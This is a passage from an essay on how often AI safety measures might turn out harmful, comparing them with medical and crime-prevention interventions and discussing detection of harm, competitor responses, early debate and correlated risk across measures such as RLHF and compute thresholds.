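The lack of control groups and repeated trials in AI safety mainly makes harm harder to notice. Suppose 10 out of 100 measures are harmful in both medicine and AI safety. Doctors might identify eight of theirs, while AI researchers, who have only one industry to study, might identify one. The observed rates would then be 8 percent and 1 percent. The absence of any grade 4 case in AI safety is therefore weak evidence that harm is rare. Over time, the proportion of measures in use that are harmful should also become higher in AI safety than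 in medicine, because people keep using harmful measures they believe are working. This problem is smaller for training methods, since a company can train two versions of a model and compare them.

Medical outcomes are also more stable. Preventing a blood clot after a stroke is good in any decade, but, as Christiano argued, speeding up AI can help in one year and do harm a few years later. Reversals should therefore be more common in AI safety than in medicine. The long delay before the final outcome is known has a less predictable effect on how often measures are reversed. Early evaluations of the Cambridge-Somerville programme missed the harm that McCord later reported, but some of that harm may have been a false alarm.

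Competitors are harder to allow for, because rival companies respond strategically to a safety policy, as a torn meniscus doesn't to surgery. Criminals are a closer comparison, because a burglar who finds police on one street can move to the next. *Crime place policy and politics* (2024) examined 17 systematic reviews of measures aimed at particular places, such as extra policing or new green space. Most of the measures reduced crime without pushing much of it into nearby areas, which suggests that people who could get around a measure don't always do so.

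AI companies have more reason to adapt than most burglars, because they gain when a rival pauses. But they may also copy a rival's cheap safety practices. Competition should therefore make measures more likely to do harm if they cause a company to lose its lead. The effect of competition on other measures is unclear.

Most crime-prevention programmes had no detectable effect, but RLHF and the founding of Anthropic clearly changed the AI industry. A better comparison for those two is the programmes that did have a detectable effect. Of those 254 results, 22 were harmful, or about 9 percent, compared with 3.4 percent of all results. Compute thresholds have had much less visible influence so far, so the large share of programmes with no detectable effect is more relevant to them.

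People in AI safety also argue about possible harms unusually early. Cabot had no survey like Ajeya Cotra's to consult before he started. If these arguments lead people to drop the worst ideas, fewer harmful measures will start. However, advance discussion is a poor substitute for a trial. Prison visits seemed sensible to many officials, and an AI company usually has even less evidence about how a new policy will affect the rest of the industry. It isn't clear whether the early debate or the lack of evidence has the larger effect.

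The small number of AI interventions makes it harder to predict how many will be harmful, especially when the same people are behind several of them, though it doesn't change the expected rate. If each of five measures has an independent 10 percent chance of doing harm, the chance that three or more are harmful is less than 1 percent. If all five instead depend on one shared assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all five are harmful is 10 percent. The expected number of harmful measures is 0.5 in both cases. A doctor's mistake about stockings has little bearing on knee surgery, whereas a mistake about how AI companies respond to competition could affect both scaling policies and the founding of Anthropic.
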